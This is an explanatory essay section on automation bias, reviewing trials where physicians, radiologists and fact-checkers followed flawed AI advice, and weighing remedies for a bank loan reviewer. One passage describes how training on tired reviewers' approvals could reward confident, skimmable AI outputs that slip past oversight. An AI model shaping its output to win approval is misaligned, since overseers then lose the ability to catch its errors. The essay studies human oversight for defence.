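Training is supposed to teach people what kinds of mistakes a system makes and how to check for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Pakistan, tested how doctors with such training handle bad advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

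| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores between the two groups was 14 points, plus or minus about 6. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the three altered cases would be about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

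The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial mainly shows that wrong information leads to worse answers. A textbook with errors on three pages would probably lower doctors' scores too. A doctor who doesn't know the right diagnosis may have no contrary evidence to overlook, so following the advice need not be automation bias. To separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information, the trial would have needed a group that worked without ChatGPT, and perhaps another that received the same wrong advice from a colleague. If doctors did much worse with the flawed advice than with none, the advice would have led them away from answers they could have reached themselves.

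The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors given the flawed advice might have scored lower than 73%, or the same. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

Long experience with the task seems to give reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly and the very experienced readers 46%, so even they were wrong more than half the time. The experiment again compared right advice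 with wrong advice and had no group without advice, but the difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers is large.

The timing of help may matter as much as its content. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases did. For the loan reviewer, an hour with twenty of the bank's past mistakes, followed by feedback, would probably be more useful than 20 hours of general lessons on AI. Similar feedback may also have helped the programmers who looked for hidden defects.

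### Warning about doubtful answers

A year later, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt shown alongside the advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors for everyone. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each score by averaging the scores from three language models from different families.

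Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% range from 1.4 to 13.9. This trial tests a remedy better than the first one did, because both groups received the same flawed advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points in each, or roughly half of the loss estimated above. But the reported result combines the flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from following good advice more readily. It also doesn't show whether the warnings led some doctors to reject correct advice.

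The researchers call their prompt a nudge, meaning a small change in presentation that steers people without adding rules. But the trial tested a second opinion as much as a nudge, because a red light from three other models is new information about the case. A control group given a general reminder to be careful would have helped separate the two effects.

The same design could mislead the loan reviewer. If three models read the same outdated register entry, all three would probably agree with refusing the man who had repaid his car loan, and the refusal would get a green light. She might then trust it more, just as misleadingly high accuracy figures raised people's trust in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues.

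### Learning from results that contradict the system

The bank's reviewers may not discover the system's faults from experience. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that doctors can fail to learn from evidence in front of them. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

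After each patient, the doctors saw whether that person had recovered. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%.

At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more people in the first group got the drug. This difference made the labels seem correct, but the labels had helped to produce it. To notice the error, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group, whose recovery rates were the same. In a second experiment, the physicians also failed to realise that the drug had no effect on anyone.

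These doctors had only the labels and the outcomes to go on, and a label is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known. A real doctor would also have test results and a patient's history. But more information might not fix the problem, because the problem comes from people's own choices, which limit the outcomes they see. A loan reviewer who trusts a "high risk" label refuses those applicants and never finds out that many would have repaid.

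The physicians' attitudes to AI had no clear effect on how they used the drug, nor did their views of the system's reliability. The bank is therefore unlikely to solve this by choosing sceptical reviewers. It could instead do the comparison for them, by showing how often borrowers with the same finances repaid under each label. That requires some loans to people the system rated as risky. Past overrides provide a few, though reviewers didn't choose those borrowers at random.

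### A second person

A colleague can catch what the first reviewer misses if the two don't make the same mistakes. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a hospital trial that covered 100 admissions and tested AI-drafted summaries of patients' stays. Junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors who then read the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones. The second reading caught errors that the first had missed, but it took up senior doctors' time.

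Adding reviewers improves accuracy less than one might expect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), 475 people checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If five people's mistakes were unrelated, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences were misjudged by nearly everybody.

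The bank would face the same problem, because two reviewers who both trust the credit register will both miss the repaid loan. Showing the second reviewer the first one's approval would make the problem worse. The second reviewer adds more by starting from different evidence, for example by phoning the lender while the first reads the file. Doing that for every refusal would roughly double the staff cost, so the bank could reserve it for large loans and cases where the first reviewer is unsure.

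### An AI system as critic or assistant

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, better than the majority of human checkers. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

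The researchers then gave people the fact-checker's help on those difficult sentences, in ten different versions. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their judgement improved where the AI was right and did not get worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy with this kind of help reached 91.3%.

A second AI system at the bank could work the same way, searching the file for documents about each debt and placing the lender's letter beside the register entry, without recommending approval or refusal. The reviewer wouldn't have to find the letter on page 31, but she would still have to decide what it means.

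When only low-confidence cases go to people, nobody reviews the system's high-confidence errors, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how many there are. The figures imply that the fact-checker was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone. These make up about 60% of the errors left after people had judged the other 280 sentences unaided. The loan system's decision about the man with the car loan would be high-confidence, since 40% is clearly above 35%, so his case might never reach a reviewer.

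Practice also removed the benefit of the help. As people became better at checking facts, the evidence alone stopped improving their results, and the versions that pushed a verdict made their results worse. A bank that tests an assistant on new staff therefore can't assume it will still help them a year later.

An AI critic goes further than an assistant by arguing that the output is wrong. Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' work, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also report that *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

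Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes the same limit in a medical trial of difficult treatment decisions. The 46 doctors who used a chatbot did only as well as the chatbot alone, though better than 46 doctors who had only web searches and reference works. This improvement benefits patients, but it doesn't show that the doctors could correct the chatbot when it was wrong.

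For the loan reviewer, a critic is most promising if it can read something the original system ignored, such as the letters in the file. A critic that reads only the five steps can check the division and the ceiling, but both are fine. The critic should also be allowed to raise no objection, so that it doesn't produce the general warnings found in two-sided explanations.

### Losing the skill to check

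All of these measures depend on reviewers being able to assess a loan themselves. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people may lose such skills. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), she argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. Operators get less practice, know less about what the system is currently doing, and have to take over in the rare situations it can't handle. A better system makes those situations rarer, which leaves operators less prepared for them.

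Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that training could make the problem worse, though they don't claim to have observed this. Developers often train models on users' approvals, and a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. Training on her approvals would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. The loan system's supplier could avoid this by training on facts the bank has verified instead of on which refusals its staff accepted.

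The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a study of 1,443 examinations done without AI. The share in which doctors found growths fell by about six percentage points after they had become used to working with an AI system.

This was an observational study, and the number of procedures had risen, so tiredness could explain some of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors found growths without the AI, so none of them had to overrule it. Doctors who find fewer growths unaided will probably also notice fewer that the AI misses, but the study did not test this.

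Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite has a similar gap. They cite developers who report that reviewing is dull, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people who regularly check an AI's work get worse at checking it. People in the Google DeepMind study got better with practice, although they did the fact-checking themselves and over a much shorter period. Whether reviewers get better or worse may depend mainly on whether they still do the underlying work or only approve it.

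Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while it is carrying out a long plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Their answer to people who would rely on better explanations and logs is more convincing. They agree that these help, but argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

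### Which remedies are worth trying

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, from prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" to rules about who may review what. They collected the ideas from other research and added a few of their own, but did not test whether they help reviewers of AI agents. The bank would therefore have weaker evidence for choosing among them than it has for the measures above.

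| Remedy | Reason to expect a benefit | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the AI | It keeps the underlying skill in use | Full assessments take far longer than reviews |
| Breaks and shorter shifts | Attention falls in long sessions | More staff for the same number of files |
| Tracking review time and requests for evidence | A reviewer who stops asking may have stopped checking | Surveillance, and staff who learn to look busy |
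| Planted errors that trigger a break or retraining | They show directly what a person misses | Time spent on false cases |
| Removing targets for the number of files | Staff no longer lose by taking care | Slower decisions |

Breaks can solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a rested reviewer may still miss a lot. Review time is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who becomes faster may be getting careless or may have learned where the mistakes usually are. Only her results on cases with known answers can show which is true.

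Working without the AI has the strongest case, because it addresses the loss of skill that the colonoscopy study measured and also lets the bank check both the reviewer and the system. If the loan reviewer assesses one file in 50 from scratch, she does four of her 200 daily files this way, which adds 32 minutes at ten minutes each instead of two. The bank can compare her answers with the system's to help estimate how often each is wrong. It can also track her unaided accuracy from year to year to see whether she is losing skill before an unusual case exposes it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may preserve skill in the same way, although it did not improve accuracy in their trial.

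New employees need to assess more than one file in 50 unaided, because they have no skill to preserve yet. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review of research on physicians, warns that AI can leave trainees with fewer cases to learn from. Someone who has only approved the loan system's recommendations may never have learned that registers lag behind repayments. The bank could have new staff assess several hundred files unaided, with feedback, before they see their first recommendation. At ten minutes each, 300 files would take a little over six working days.
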